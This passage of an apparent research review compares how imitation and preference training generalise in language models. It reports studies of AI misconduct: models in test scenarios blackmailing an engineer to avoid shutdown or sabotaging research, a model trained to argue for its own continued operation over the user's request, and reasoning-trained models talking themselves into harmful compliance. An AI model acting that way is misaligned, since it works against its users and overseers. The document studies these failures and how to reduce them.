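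Later work found that models need more data to learn reasoning than to learn format. *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Raghavendra and colleagues, in which formatting and style stopped improving after as few as 100 examples, while reasoning kept improving with more. In the 2026 paper's experiments with a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, a little imitation training that taught only the form of a reasoned answer was enough for reinforcement learning to then improve the reasoning.

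Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, made the hypothesis precise enough to measure. They ask how long a program has to be to reach a score of $\delta$ on a task $T$ if it can use a pretrained model's weights $\theta$:

$$C(T_\delta\mid\theta)=\min_{P}\left\{\text{length}(P):\ \text{score}_T(P_\theta)\ge\delta\right\}$$

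The program $P$ can contain a prompt, some training examples or a small set of extra weights. Without a program, none of the three pretrained models tested solved more than 29.6% of a set of school mathematics problems. A program of 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes) raised the score of the largest model, Olmo 3 32B, to 72.2%. A program of around 150 kilobytes raised it to 78.4%, and much longer programs added little. The hypothesis is compatible with Raghavendra's finding, because reaching a fairly good score can take very little information, while improving it slightly can take far more.

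A short program can still describe a procedure. For example, the rule "if the question fits more than one entry, ask which; otherwise answer" takes fewer than 100 characters. So even if the hypothesis is right, a few demonstrations could bring out either a procedure or a surface form.

### Scores that fall before they rise

What a model seems to have learned can depend on when training stops. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the pretrained Qwen3 14B on about 20,000 mathematics problems with reasoning traces, the written working a model produces before its answer. A larger Qwen model wrote the traces, and the researchers kept only those that reached the correct answer.

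The table shows the model's scores over eight passes through this data. AIME24 is a set of 30 competition mathematics problems. The training data did not cover the other three tests, which are LiveCodeBench (programming), GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) and IFEval (following precise instructions). Scores are percentages averaged over three runs.

| Passes over the data | AIME24 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA-Diamond | IFEval | Tokens per coding answer |
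|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14.7 | 37.5 | 41.8 | 64.2 | 800 |
| ¼ | 24.3 | 15.5 | 29.3 | 35.6 | 14,700 |
| 1 | 48.3 | 42.0 | 46.1 | 58.2 | 18,800 |
| 4 | 61.3 | 53.3 | 60.0 | 65.9 | 13,400 |
| 8 | 66.0 | 54.5 | 63.4 | 68.4 | 12,600 |

After a quarter of one pass through the training data, the model's coding answers were about 18 times longer and it solved fewer than half as many problems as before training. It had picked up the length of the traces before it could use them to solve problems. With more training the answers got shorter again, and all four scores ended higher than before training. If training had stopped after one pass, the model would have shown a large gain in mathematics and a loss in instruction following, a pattern usually described as imitation failing to generalise.

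The written answers changed in the same way. Halfway through the first pass, the model repeatedly wrote that it was stuck on a geometry problem, but it never switched to a simpler approach and ran out of tokens. After eight passes, it solved the problem by two methods, found that the results disagreed, and corrected the faulty step.

Repetition mattered more than the number of different problems. With the same batch size and number of training steps, eight passes over 2,500 problems gave 61.7% on AIME24, while one pass over 20,000 gave 48.0%. Training can still go on too long. Performance declined broadly when Ren and colleagues doubled the learning rate and held it constant for 16 passes.

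Longer training does not always help. Chu and colleagues found that further imitation made models worse when tested under a changed rule, though their demonstrations contained no long traces. The tests that Ren and colleagues used are also milder in one respect, because they change the subject matter but never reverse a rule that the training data followed. Each test also requires only a single response, so the recovery is not direct evidence about conversations.

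### Reasoning from a number game

Ren and colleagues next kept the method the same and varied the demonstrations. In one version they deleted the traces and left only the step-by-step answers. In another they replaced the answers with solutions written by people, many of them short or missing steps. They also made a set of traces from Countdown, a game where players combine given numbers to reach a target. The table shows Qwen3 14B's scores after training on each set, with MMLU-Pro as a broad test of knowledge and reasoning.

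| Demonstrations | AIME24 | LiveCodeBench | MMLU-Pro | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.7 | 37.5 | 61.8 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics with traces | 66.0 | 55.1 | 74.4 | 68.9 |
| Mathematics without traces | 17.0 | 40.3 | 69.1 | 71.7 |
| Mathematics, solutions by people | 14.0 | 20.4 | 59.0 | 52.8 |
| Countdown with traces | 41.7 | 43.8 | 65.4 | 61.3 |

Training on solution traces from Countdown, a number game that requires only arithmetic, raised a model's score on competition mathematics from 14.7% to 41.7%. Training on answers to real mathematics problems, without traces, raised it only to 17.0%. In the Countdown traces, a solver tries a combination, sees that it fails, goes back and checks the next one. A model that had learned only the topic and wording of the game should not improve this much at geometry or number theory. This is some of the best evidence that imitation can teach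 a procedure, or at least teach a model to use one it already has.

The traces are also much longer than the bare answers, and they teach the model to write more before it answers. Writing more doesn't seem to be enough by itself. After eight passes over the mathematics traces, a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model wrote about 30,000 tokens per AIME24 problem, up from about 7,000, but its score went from 5.7% to 5.0%. The model had learned to imitate the wording of a check without carrying one out. On one problem, it found the right candidates early, then wrote "Let me check 17, 53, 71" dozens of times until it ran out of tokens. The training did help elsewhere, raising the model's MMLU-Pro score from 22.0% to 33.7%.

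Model strength depends on more than size. InternLM2.5 has 20 billion parameters, but before training it was much worse at mathematics than Qwen3 14B. Training on the Countdown traces raised its AIME24 score only from 1.7% to 2.3%, while training on the mathematics traces raised it to 16.7%. Ren and colleagues suggest that Countdown teaches search and checking but little mathematics, so a model must already know the mathematics to benefit.

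They also compared how well the trained 14-billion and 1.7-billion-parameter models predicted the same 11 training responses. The larger model's clearest advantage was on words such as "therefore", "alternatively" and "wait", where the writer draws a conclusion or changes approach. The smaller model predicted calculations fairly well but was worse at predicting when the writer would reconsider them.

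*LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (2025) found that a few thousand examples were enough to teach long reasoning, and that their logical structure mattered more than the content of individual steps. A student model can also inherit poor structure from its teacher. According to *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy* (2026), DeepSeek-R1 followed one proposal directly with another 53% of the time, compared with 34% for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. Qwen3 8B showed more of this pattern after training on DeepSeek-R1's traces than after training on gpt-oss-120b's. Ren and colleagues cite this study as evidence that traces with fewer branches transfer better, even when all the traces are correct.

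Imitation can beat reinforcement learning when the traces are this useful. Ren and colleagues also trained Qwen3 14B with GRPO, using the same problems and number of updates. Imitation scored higher on all five reasoning benchmarks. Against the better of two GRPO runs, it scored 66.0% to 19.7% on AIME24 and 55.1% to 44.0% on LiveCodeBench. Results on instruction following and truthfulness were mixed. The researchers caution against treating this as a general ranking, because they didn't match total computation or generated tokens, and GRPO is sensitive to reward design. Imitation also used a larger model's reasoning, while GRPO relied on good reasoning appearing in the model's own attempts.

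### The same persistence with harmful requests

Training on mathematics traces also made the model easier to misuse. Of 300 harmful requests, Qwen3 14B fully complied with 20.0% before training, 23.3% after imitating the answers alone and 53.7% after imitating the answers with traces. Both training sets used the same problems and final answers, none of which concerned anything harmful.

Ren and colleagues found that the trained model often began with a warning, then justified helping, for example by calling the request educational. A search for such phrases flagged 6.3% of responses before training, 31.0% after training without traces and 67.3% after training with them. Their explanation is that the model learned to keep looking for a way around obstacles, and treated its own tendency to refuse as another obstacle. If so, the model generalised the procedure to cases where it shouldn't have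 applied it. A phrase search can't establish this explanation, but the large gap between training with and without traces suggests that the reasoning was responsible rather than the mathematics.

### Demonstrations that give reasons

In a demonstration of good conduct, the explanation can matter as much as the working in a mathematics solution. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic changed the training of its Claude models after some of them misbehaved in fictional scenarios. For example, a model working as an agent with tools might blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down.

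The researchers attribute much of the problem to a gap in preference-based training. Most of the Claude 4 models' training in harmless behaviour was RLHF on chats without tools. This was enough when people used the models mainly for chat, but the harmless behaviour did not carry over to agents. Training on comparisons between responses had therefore not taught the models a rule that held in both settings. When the researchers later added more varied instructions and descriptions of unneeded tools to reinforcement learning on chats, behaviour in the agent scenarios improved slightly faster.

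They also tried imitation, mostly with Claude Sonnet 4. In the test scenarios, the model had a chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

| Demonstrations | Rate of misconduct |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Near-copies of the test, correct actions (30 million tokens) | 15% |
| Near-copies, with more discussion of the ethics | about 3% |
| The same, with about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
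| Advice to users who face a dilemma (3 million tokens) | about 1% |
| Advice, without the final rewriting step | 19% |

For the first set of demonstrations, Kutasov and colleagues generated scenarios nearly identical to the tests and kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the model behaved well. Training on them reduced misconduct only from 22% to 15%. Selecting transcripts with the preference model from RLHF worked even less well. The researchers think the preference model was bad at evaluating behaviour in such situations.

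To get better responses, the researchers gave the model extra instructions, such as being open about its uncertainty and leaving final decisions to people, and removed these instructions before training. The responses then discussed the ethics of the choice more often, and misconduct fell to about 3%.

The advice conversations are the stronger test of whether a procedure transferred. In them, the user has the dilemma and the model only gives advice, without using tools. Training on them still changed what the model did as an agent, and 3 million tokens of them worked as well as 85 million tokens of near-copies. The model trained on advice also did best on an overall measure of misconduct in a broader automated audit. Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose training included near-copies, almost never blackmailed anyone in the original tests, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more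 often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic trained with the later methods.

The advice format alone reduced misconduct only from 22% to 19%. This was the result without the final step, in which Claude reread each reply alongside the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution, a document on how Claude should think and behave, and rewrote the reply to fit it better. The first drafts had already come from a model instructed to follow the constitution. Rewriting may have changed the judgment, tone and detail of a reply as well as its reasons, so the experiment shows that better demonstrations help but doesn't isolate the effect of giving reasons.

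Kutasov and colleagues used imitation for most of these experiments because it was quicker to run. They say that reinforcement learning on the same prompts, with suitable rewards, had similar effects, but give no figures. This suggests that the choice of situations and the standard for a good response can matter more than the choice of method.

### A sentence about boxes

de la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, examined the role of reasons with a much simpler habit. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on mathematics solutions that put the final answer in a box, then asked it about other subjects. It used a box in 10.3% of its answers. When each training response began with a sentence stating that the model always boxes its final answer, the rate rose to 94.5%.

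Part of this effect did not come from the reason. Replacing the sentence with "This is one question from a larger set of problems" still raised the rate to 62.5%, which the researchers can't explain. Other filler sentences gave rates as low as 21.5%. Some of the benefit of longer explanations could also come from something other than their content, so experiments on reasons need filler controls like these.

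The stated rule still worked best. It also worked when the training loss left out the boxed answer, with a rate of 97.4%. The model had apparently learned to state the rule and then follow what it had written. In a conversation, such a statement would stay in the history and could also guide later turns.

De la Fuente and Conmy trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model on single exchanges in which the assistant argued for its own continued operation. A second model then talked to it for up to eight turns in each of 36 scenarios about shutdown or replacement. The more explicit the reasons in training, the more strongly the model argued for itself. As a university help-desk assistant, it kept recommending that it stay available during a system change, even after the user repeatedly asked for just a short note. The habit carried over from single exchanges to longer conversations, along with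 a tendency to put it ahead of the user's request. The control responses kept some practical arguments for continued operation, so this experiment compares stronger reasons with weaker ones.

The reasons behind demonstrations can also come from earlier training. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a Llama model on different documents, then trained both to imitate the same statements about cheese, such as preferring cream cheese to Brie. One set of documents explained these preferences by a liking for affordable things and the other by a liking for American ones. The first model then preferred cheaper options in art and transport, while the second favoured pro-American positions in politics. The demonstrations fitted both reasons, and the earlier documents determined which one each model learned.

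The same method worked on more serious behaviour. Li and colleagues trained two Qwen models on documents explaining why an AI should accept being replaced, then trained them to imitate single-turn conversations. When the models acted as agents on long tasks with tools, their misconduct rates fell from 68% to 5% and from 54% to 7%. Imitating conversations with visible reasoning, without the documents, lowered the rates only to 48% and 14%. With enough conversations, however, one model's rate fell close to zero without the documents.

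### Variety, wording and later training

A model can learn a narrow rule from a narrow set of prompts, however good the responses are. Zhou and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models on 2,000 examples each and found that answers to varied questions from the Stack Exchange websites worked better than equally polished how-to articles. Using up to sixteen times as many Stack Exchange examples brought no further improvement. Filtering the examples for quality raised the average grade by half a point on a six-point scale.

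A model can learn to respond to the style of an instruction as well as its content. *When Style Breaks Safety* (2025) found that training a Llama model on instructions in one style improved its answers to test instructions in that style but generally made it worse at following others. The model also became more likely to comply with harmful requests in that style. Adding training examples without the style reduced the improvement on instructions that had it.

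How familiar the wording is to the model also matters. Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues (2025), in *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments*, trained more than 1,000 models and found that perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to a model, consistently predicted how well imitation worked, often better than the similarity between the training data and the test did. De la Fuente and Conmy had the student model and GPT-4.1 each rewrite the same responses. Training on the student's own versions preserved more of its accuracy on science questions, but training on GPT-4.1's versions taught the intended behaviour more strongly. The smaller loss of accuracy fits Shenfeld and colleagues' finding that models forget less when training changes them less.

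A model may lose a procedure during further training even if the procedure transfers well. De la Fuente and Conmy took a model that Li and colleagues had trained by imitation alone and trained it further on its own answers to ordinary requests. At the worst point, the model had lost 88% of its improvement in conduct. A model that had first been trained on the explanatory documents lost 39%. Both figures come from single runs.

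### Conditions for learning a procedure

The conditions in the table depend on one another. Long training helped Qwen3 14B when the data had good traces, but the smallest model mainly learned to write more from the same traces. Training on human-written solutions led to little or no recovery.

| Condition | Evidence that it helps | Limits of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Visible reasoning | Ren and colleagues: 41.7% on AIME24 after number-game traces, 17.0% after mathematics answers without traces. Kutasov and colleagues: misconduct about 3% with discussion of the ethics, 15% with correct actions alone | Compliance with harmful requests rose to 53.7%. In the box experiment, an irrelevant sentence had much of the effect of a reason |
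| Data quality | Kutasov and colleagues: misconduct about 1% with rewritten advice, 19% without the rewriting. Ren and colleagues: 40.3% on coding after model-written answers, 20.4% after uneven human ones | Rewriting changes several things at once, and the two sets of mathematics answers also differ in style |
| Variety | Lin and colleagues: varied command names in training let a model play Sokoban with renamed commands. Zhou and colleagues: varied questions better than how-to articles alone | Varied commands did not help with harder puzzles, and the question sets came from different websites |
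| Model strength | Ren and colleagues: large gains on most tests at 14 billion parameters, longer answers and few gains at 1.7 billion | Size is a poor measure of strength, since a 20-billion-parameter model gained little from the number game |
| Training length | Ren and colleagues: coding fell from 37.5% to 15.5%, then rose to 54.5% | The tests changed the subject but not the rule |

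## Tests of preference-trained models outside their training setting

Most experiments so far tested models on tasks close to their training tasks. Some researchers have tested preference-trained models in less familiar settings, such as office work with email tools or conversations with an adversarial auditor. These tests are closer to how people use models, but they rarely include a model that learned the same behaviour by imitation alone. They can therefore show how far a behaviour carries over, but usually not whether imitation would have done worse.

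### Keeping a character under pressure

In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) trained three chat models of 4 to 8 billion parameters to take on 11 characters, including sarcastic, poetic and loving ones. For each character, they wrote a "constitution" of about ten first-person statements about how the assistant behaves. They then trained the models in two stages, first on preferences and then by imitation.

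In the preference stage, a larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, answered prompts with the constitution in its instructions, and the model in training answered the same prompts without it. DPO used the larger model's answers as the chosen responses and those of the model in training as the rejected ones. The loss also included the imitation term that reduces likelihood displacement, with a weight of 0.1. Because the chosen and rejected responses came from different models, the model in training learned the general differences between the two models along with the character.

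The model then wrote its own data for the imitation stage, which consisted of 10,000 answers to prompts about its character, such as a request for a Wikipedia-style biography of itself, and 2,000 ten-turn conversations in which it played both speakers. Maiya and colleagues trained it to imitate these texts. The preference stage had taught the model to answer in character, and the imitation stage trained it to describe that character and stay in character over a conversation.

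The researchers tested whether the character was more than role-play by adding instructions to 500 new prompts, telling the models to drop any role-play and answer naturally. A classifier trained on the models' ordinary answers then predicted which of the 11 characters had written each response. When the character came only from a system prompt, models often went back to sounding like a generic assistant. The trained models kept their characters better, and those with both stages of training did better than those with only the preference stage.

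In a second, two-turn test, the original model, without any character training, answered a prompt. The user then said "Tell me more", and the trained model gave the second answer. The table gives the classifier's F1 score on the second answer, averaged over the characters. Random guessing would score about 0.09.

| Training | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference stage only | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
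| Both stages | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.95 |

After the preference stage, the models usually stayed in character following a first turn that pointed towards an ordinary assistant. The imitation stage then removed about 60% to 75% of the remaining shortfall. Both speakers were in character in the self-written conversations, so the models got no direct practice from them at recovering from an out-of-character answer. An automatic judge also found the fully trained models' answers more coherent than those of models trained only through the preference stage in 75% to 88% of comparisons.

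These results compare two stages of training that differed in more than method. The imitation stage added more training, longer conversations and self-descriptions that explicitly stated the character's traits. In the box experiment by de la Fuente and Conmy, stating a rule made a habit spread much further, and the self-descriptions may have had a similar effect. The imitation stage also depended on the preference stage, because the preference-trained model wrote its data. A fairer test would train one model to imitate GLM's in-character answers and another with DPO on the pairs, then put both through the same second stage. Maiya and colleagues did not train the first model.

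### From chat to tool use

In an informal 2026 follow-up, another researcher tested the same models as agents, using 10 of the 11 characters. Each model received a long system prompt that described a work setting and listed the available tools, followed by a user's task. It then called tools and received simulated results over several turns until it sent an email. The researcher ran the original study's classifier on the body of the email.

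On ordinary chat prompts, the classifier recognised the characters of the fully trained models with an F1 of 0.86 to 0.94, depending on the model. On the emails, the score fell to between 0.29 and 0.55. For models that had completed only the preference stage, it was 0.18 to 0.26, and for models with no character training it was close to chance.

The imitation stage therefore contributed a lot to transfer. It added at least 0.29 for the model that reached 0.55, whereas the preference stage had added no more than about 0.17 to any model. This goes against a simple version of the hypothesis, in which preference pairs teach something general and imitation only adds wording. The result doesn't show that imitation would have worked as well without the preference stage.

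Emails differ from chat answers, so the researcher also tested how much of the fall came from the format. In this control, the system prompt left out the material about tools, and the model drafted an email without sending it. Most of the fall came from the tool-use setting and a smaller part from the email format. The control removed both the list of tools and the turns spent calling them, so it doesn't separate their effects. One possible cause is that, by the time the model writes the email, its recent turns are commands that show no character.

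The scores have other weaknesses. The classifier was trained on chat answers to the same kind of prompts as the chat test, which favours chat, and it may miss a character that comes across differently in an email. All the models were small, and the results varied widely between characters. Sounding less like the character can also be the right choice, since a sarcastic assistant should probably leave out the sarcasm when it writes to a client for the user.

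The classifier also measures only how the email sounds, not whether a model trained to be loving chose different actions from one trained to be impulsive. Comparing their actions would be better evidence of whether the training had taught a procedure. Still, the fall is consistent with Kutasov and colleagues' finding that harmless behaviour learned through RLHF on chats did not carry over to Claude models working as agents.

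### Ten failures and 1,601 proposed methods

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, used AI agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to search for training methods that reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour in models of 2 to 7 billion parameters. Five agents worked on each kind for up to 48 hours. They repeatedly proposed a method, trained the model with it for about half an hour and checked the model's scores on three to five benchmarks. The agents could not use responses from stronger models, and the researchers excluded methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

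For each benchmark, the study measured how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score a method closed:

$$\text{closed}=\frac{\text{score}-\text{baseline}}{1-\text{baseline}}$$

A model that improves from 0.6 to 0.8 closes half the gap. The overall score is the geometric mean over the benchmarks, so a method that brings no improvement on one of them scores zero overall. According to Anthropic, the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure.

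Imitation was the main training method in 56% of the 1,601 proposals, and preference training was the main method in 28%. Another 14% used self-distillation, which trains a model to match the output probabilities of another version of itself. These shares are weak evidence of which method works best, because the agents tended to follow the most common approach in the literature on each failure. The paper's discussion identifies the winning method for deception and sycophancy, and the methods that agents favoured for three other failures.

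| Failure | Training method | Held-out test |
|---|---|---|
| Deception | Winner: imitation, with matched true and false statements | New incentives to deceive |
| Sycophancy | Winner: self-distillation from an altered copy of the model | User pushback over several turns |
| Power seeking | Favoured: preference training in 95% of proposals, mostly DPO | New text-adventure games |
| Jailbreaks (disguised harmful requests) | Favoured: first imitation, often with direct editing of the model's tendency to refuse, then preference training | A new family of jailbreaks |
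| Concealing uncertainty | Favoured: first imitation, then preference training | Science questions |

The discussion doesn't single out a method for the other five failures, which are prompt injection (following instructions hidden in a document or tool result), hallucination, social bias, privacy violation and reward hacking.

The closest thing to a comparison comes from the benchmarks on jailbreaks and concealing uncertainty, where the agents switched from imitation to preference training because it scored better. This is some evidence for preference training on those benchmarks. But the agents also changed the data and other details between proposals and built on earlier results, so the later methods had other advantages besides the different loss.

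The winning method for deception used imitation with well-chosen prompts. Some training prompts contained a false statement, such as that the capital of Australia is Sydney, and asked the model to continue truthfully. The target response was a short correction followed by the model's own answer. Matching prompts contained the true statement, and their target responses continued without a correction. Since the paired prompts differed only in whether the statement was true, the model couldn't fit both by always correcting the user.

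This method used the ordinary imitation loss on 2,000 to 2,600 examples and closed 82% of the gap. It resembles the pair of ambiguous and clear prompts in the log-linear model, where imitation could also learn the rule. The important contrast was between two prompts, so the method didn't need a rejected response. The best proposal from a human researcher for the same failure also used imitation rather than preference training, because Razin and colleagues had measured a fall in refusals after DPO.

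### Whether the ten fixes carried over

The top method for each failure beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents never saw. The sycophancy benchmark tested whether the model resisted a user's false assumption over several turns. The top method for sycophancy improved the model's performance on it without preference pairs, which is direct evidence that a multi-turn benefit does not require them.

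Chen, Wen and Kirchner then used Petri, an auditing tool in which one model invents scenarios and converses with the model under test. They ran audits of one, three and five turns, and a judge scored the worst behaviour in each conversation from 1 (safest) to 10. The selected methods did better than no training on "almost every alignment failure and turn budget", including when the researchers used them to train models up to 4.7 times larger. The result on larger models shows that a training method can be reused on other models, which is different from a single trained model handling a new situation.

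In three-turn audits, the top-ranked method for deception lowered the average score from 7.5 to 5.7. A mid-ranked method reached 5.4, so further benchmark gains did not make the model more honest in conversation. For prompt injection, the top-ranked method lowered the score from 8.7 to 2.1, while a mid-ranked method reached 2.5.

The agents' optimisation target had a large effect on transfer. When they worked on prompt injection with only one benchmark, the winning method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. It closed 2.0% on a second benchmark and −11.9% on a third, where it made the model worse. Teams that worked on jailbreaks with a single benchmark also produced almost no average improvement on three others. A method chosen because it works in several settings has already shown some generalisation, whichever loss it uses.

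The fixes also lowered scores for following precise instructions. Scores fell for all ten winning methods, by 9.5 to 12.0 points for five of the failures. The study's check for damaged abilities did not flag these drops because the samples were small. Chen, Wen and Kirchner also did not test whether the improvements survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

### Restricting the training objective

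In a separate experiment on sycophancy, Chen, Wen and Kirchner restricted which methods the agents could use. They say the result shows that the training objective matters more than the data.

| What the agents could use | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|
| Imitation of public data only | 6.0% |
| Imitation of any data the agents could build | 4.5% |
| The same, plus self-distillation | 18.7% |
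| Any method | 26.4% |

Plain imitation did badly here even when the agents were free to construct the data. The researchers ruled out preference training in all three restricted runs, so this result doesn't compare the two methods. The winning method in the unrestricted run didn't use preference training either, and instead trained the model to match a copy of itself whose internal activity the agents had pushed away from sycophancy.

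The geometric mean also makes imitation look weaker than it was on some benchmarks. With free choice of data, imitation closed 37.0% of the gap on a test of honest feedback but only 1.1% on a test about personal conflicts, which lowered its overall score. The researchers ran each condition once and did not test the restricted methods on the held-out benchmark or with Petri. The experiment therefore shows that self-distillation helped on the benchmarks the agents were working on, but not whether the improvement transfers to other tests.

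The paper's most direct argument for preference training in conversations is in an example proposal by one of the agents. The model answers a question, the user objects with a line such as "Are you sure?", and DPO trains the model to prefer a reply that keeps the first answer to one that gives in. According to the proposal, imitating good transcripts "never pushes probability mass off the model's own caving completion", so the model gives in again on new prompts. The agent predicts that preference training will teach the model to hold a well-supported position in general.

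That is a prediction, because the agents wrote their proposals before any training and the paper reports no result for this one. The stated reason is also overstated. The probabilities of all possible replies add up to one, so making the firm reply more likely must make some others less likely. DPO's advantage is that it trains directly against the reply that gives in.

The preference pairs also always favour keeping the first answer, so a model could satisfy them by never accepting a correction, even when the user is right. Adding cases where the user is right might not be enough, since Kumar and colleagues' self-correction experiments showed that a model can learn to take the same action every time even when trained on both kinds of example.

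### RLHF with an imitation baseline

In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) compared models trained only by imitation with models trained by RLHF, using 7-billion-parameter Llama models. For summarisation, they trained on Reddit posts and tested on news articles. For instruction following, they took existing models from the AlpacaFarm project and tested them on two sets of new instructions. GPT-4 judged whether each answer was better than a reference answer.

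RLHF beat imitation on every test, on both familiar and new material. To see whether it also generalised better, the researchers measured how much each model's win rate fell on the new material. If RLHF fell from 60% to 45% and imitation from 40% to 25%, for example, both would lose 15 points, so RLHF's lead on new material might just be the lead it already had.

By this measure, RLHF had a clear advantage over imitation only on the hardest set of new instructions, where each instruction contained several steps that often built on each other. On summaries and the easier set of new instructions, performance fell by similar amounts for both methods, although RLHF's win rate in direct comparisons with imitation rose by about 3.5 points on the easier set. The hardest set is the closest of these tests to a multi-turn task, but the user gives all the steps in one message, and the model never has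 to handle a reply to its own answer.

The comparison with the imitation baseline is also unmatched, because the RLHF models started from the imitation-trained ones and then received human preference comparisons and further training. For instruction following, the demonstrations came from an older OpenAI model, while the preference comparisons came from people judging the imitation-trained model's answers. RLHF's advantage on the hardest set could come from the extra information, the on-policy training or the preference comparisons themselves.

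Kirk and colleagues could partly separate these with best-of-16, in which the imitation-trained model writes 16 answers and the reward model from RLHF picks one. This beat RLHF at summarising both Reddit posts and news articles. The reward model agreed with human choices 75.8% of the time on Reddit summaries and 71.6% on news summaries, where people also agreed with each other less. A preference learned in one setting can therefore be useful in another, even if the model that writes the answers has learned only by imitation. However, RLHF did better than best-of-16 at following instructions.

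RLHF also made the summaries more alike. Across 16 summaries of the same post, those from the RLHF model varied much less in wording and meaning than those from the imitation model. Summaries of different posts also became slightly more similar. Learning a rule about what makes a good summary would not by itself reduce the number of ways to write one, so training had probably changed the surface form too. Strengthening the penalty for moving away from the imitation-trained model did not restore the variety, and it lowered performance.

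Later work suggests that this loss isn't specific to preference training. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) followed two lines of models through imitation, DPO and reinforcement learning. The models trained to reason at length before answering lost most of their output variety during imitation, while those trained to answer directly lost the most during DPO. DPO slightly increased variety in the reasoning models on three mathematics and coding tasks. The paper suggests that the effect of imitation on variety depends on how broad the imitation data are.

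### What DPO learns about new comparisons

Researchers can also test a preference-trained model by having it compare unfamiliar responses. DPO implicitly gives every response a reward, $\beta h_\theta(y)$, based on how much more likely training has made that response. The model has learned to prefer whichever of two responses has the higher reward, so researchers can check its preferences without having it generate text.

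Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, compared this implicit reward with a separate reward model of the kind used in RLHF, training both on the same comparisons. They trained three models of 2 to 7 billion parameters on one of three preference datasets, then tested each on new pairs from that dataset and on five other datasets.

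The separate reward model and the implicit reward were about equally accurate on data similar to their training data, where the separate model was more accurate in 52% of experiments. On other datasets, it was more accurate in over 90%. Across five settings where the data differed from the training data, the implicit reward's accuracy fell by 3% on average and by 7% at most. The separate model also did better in tests that changed only the prompts or only the source of the responses.

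These differences are small, but they affected later training. Lin, Seto and colleagues used each reward to label new responses from a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, then trained the model further with DPO. One round of DPO on the original comparisons had raised the model's length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 from 5.9% to 10.1%. Two more rounds raised it to 13.9% with labels from the separate reward model, but only to 11.1% with labels from the implicit reward. On-policy responses helped more when the labels came from a model that performed better on the new data. This fits the argument by Swamy and colleagues that judging responses is easier to learn than producing them.

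*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) gives a more specific explanation. A separate reward model computes its score from the language model's internal representation of the response, while an implicit reward is computed from the probabilities of the exact tokens. The paper finds, in theory and in experiments, that implicit rewards depend more on superficial cues in individual tokens. They often did worse than separate reward models when the wording changed, and sometimes on data similar to the training data as well. Two models trained on the same preference pairs can therefore differ in how much they rely on surface form. Neither study compares these reward models with a model trained by imitation.

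## What each method changes inside the model

Two models can give the same answers for different reasons, so researchers supplement behavioural tests by comparing a model's weights, activations (the numbers the network computes while it processes text) or next-token probabilities before and after training. Many of these studies use cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when their directions are unrelated. None of these measures can show whether a change is to a procedure or to surface form. Interventions are more informative, because researchers alter one part of the network and check whether the behaviour changes.

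### Toxic text after DPO

In each layer of a language model, a block of units reads the current internal state $\mathbf{z}$ and adds to it:

$$\text{MLP}(\mathbf{z})=\sum_i g(\mathbf{k}_i\cdot\mathbf{z})\,\mathbf{v}_i$$

The function $g$ turns the match between the key vector $\mathbf{k}_i$ and the state into a level of activity for unit $i$. The unit then adds its value vector $\mathbf{v}_i$ in proportion to that level. Some value vectors make particular kinds of words, including insults and obscenities, more likely.

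In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) located such toxic units in GPT-2 medium, a 355-million-parameter model. They then ran DPO on pairs of ordinary and toxic continuations of Wikipedia sentences. On prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, the model's average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208. Yet the weights had barely changed, with every part of the network keeping a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original version, and the toxic units were still there. Many tiny changes in earlier layers had shifted the internal state so that it no longer matched the toxic units' keys. When the researchers multiplied seven of those keys by ten, the toxicity score rose to 0.458.

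DPO left the model's ability to produce toxic text in place and changed when the model used it. Lee and colleagues suggest this happened because DPO penalises moving away from the reference model. They did not train a model by imitation, so the experiment can't show whether imitation would have removed the toxic units or also bypassed them.

Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, dispute how the bypass works. In GPT-2 medium and three larger models, they copied the activity of chosen units from the DPO-trained model into the original one. Copying the activity of the 256 most toxic units reproduced only 2.5% to 24% of DPO's effect, depending on the model. It should have reproduced most of the effect if DPO worked mainly by quietening toxic units. In Llama 3.1 8B, DPO lowered toxicity from 0.496 to 0.241, but copying those units lowered it only to 0.488.

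DPO instead slightly shifted the activity of units throughout the network. Just over half of them now pushed less towards toxicity, and the rest pushed more. Copying all the units in the first group brought Llama's score down to 0.278, and in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B it reduced toxicity more than DPO itself had. This is partly to be expected, because the researchers left out the units that pushed more towards toxicity. Both studies found that the weights changed very little and that the original abilities survived.

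### Two readings of a small change

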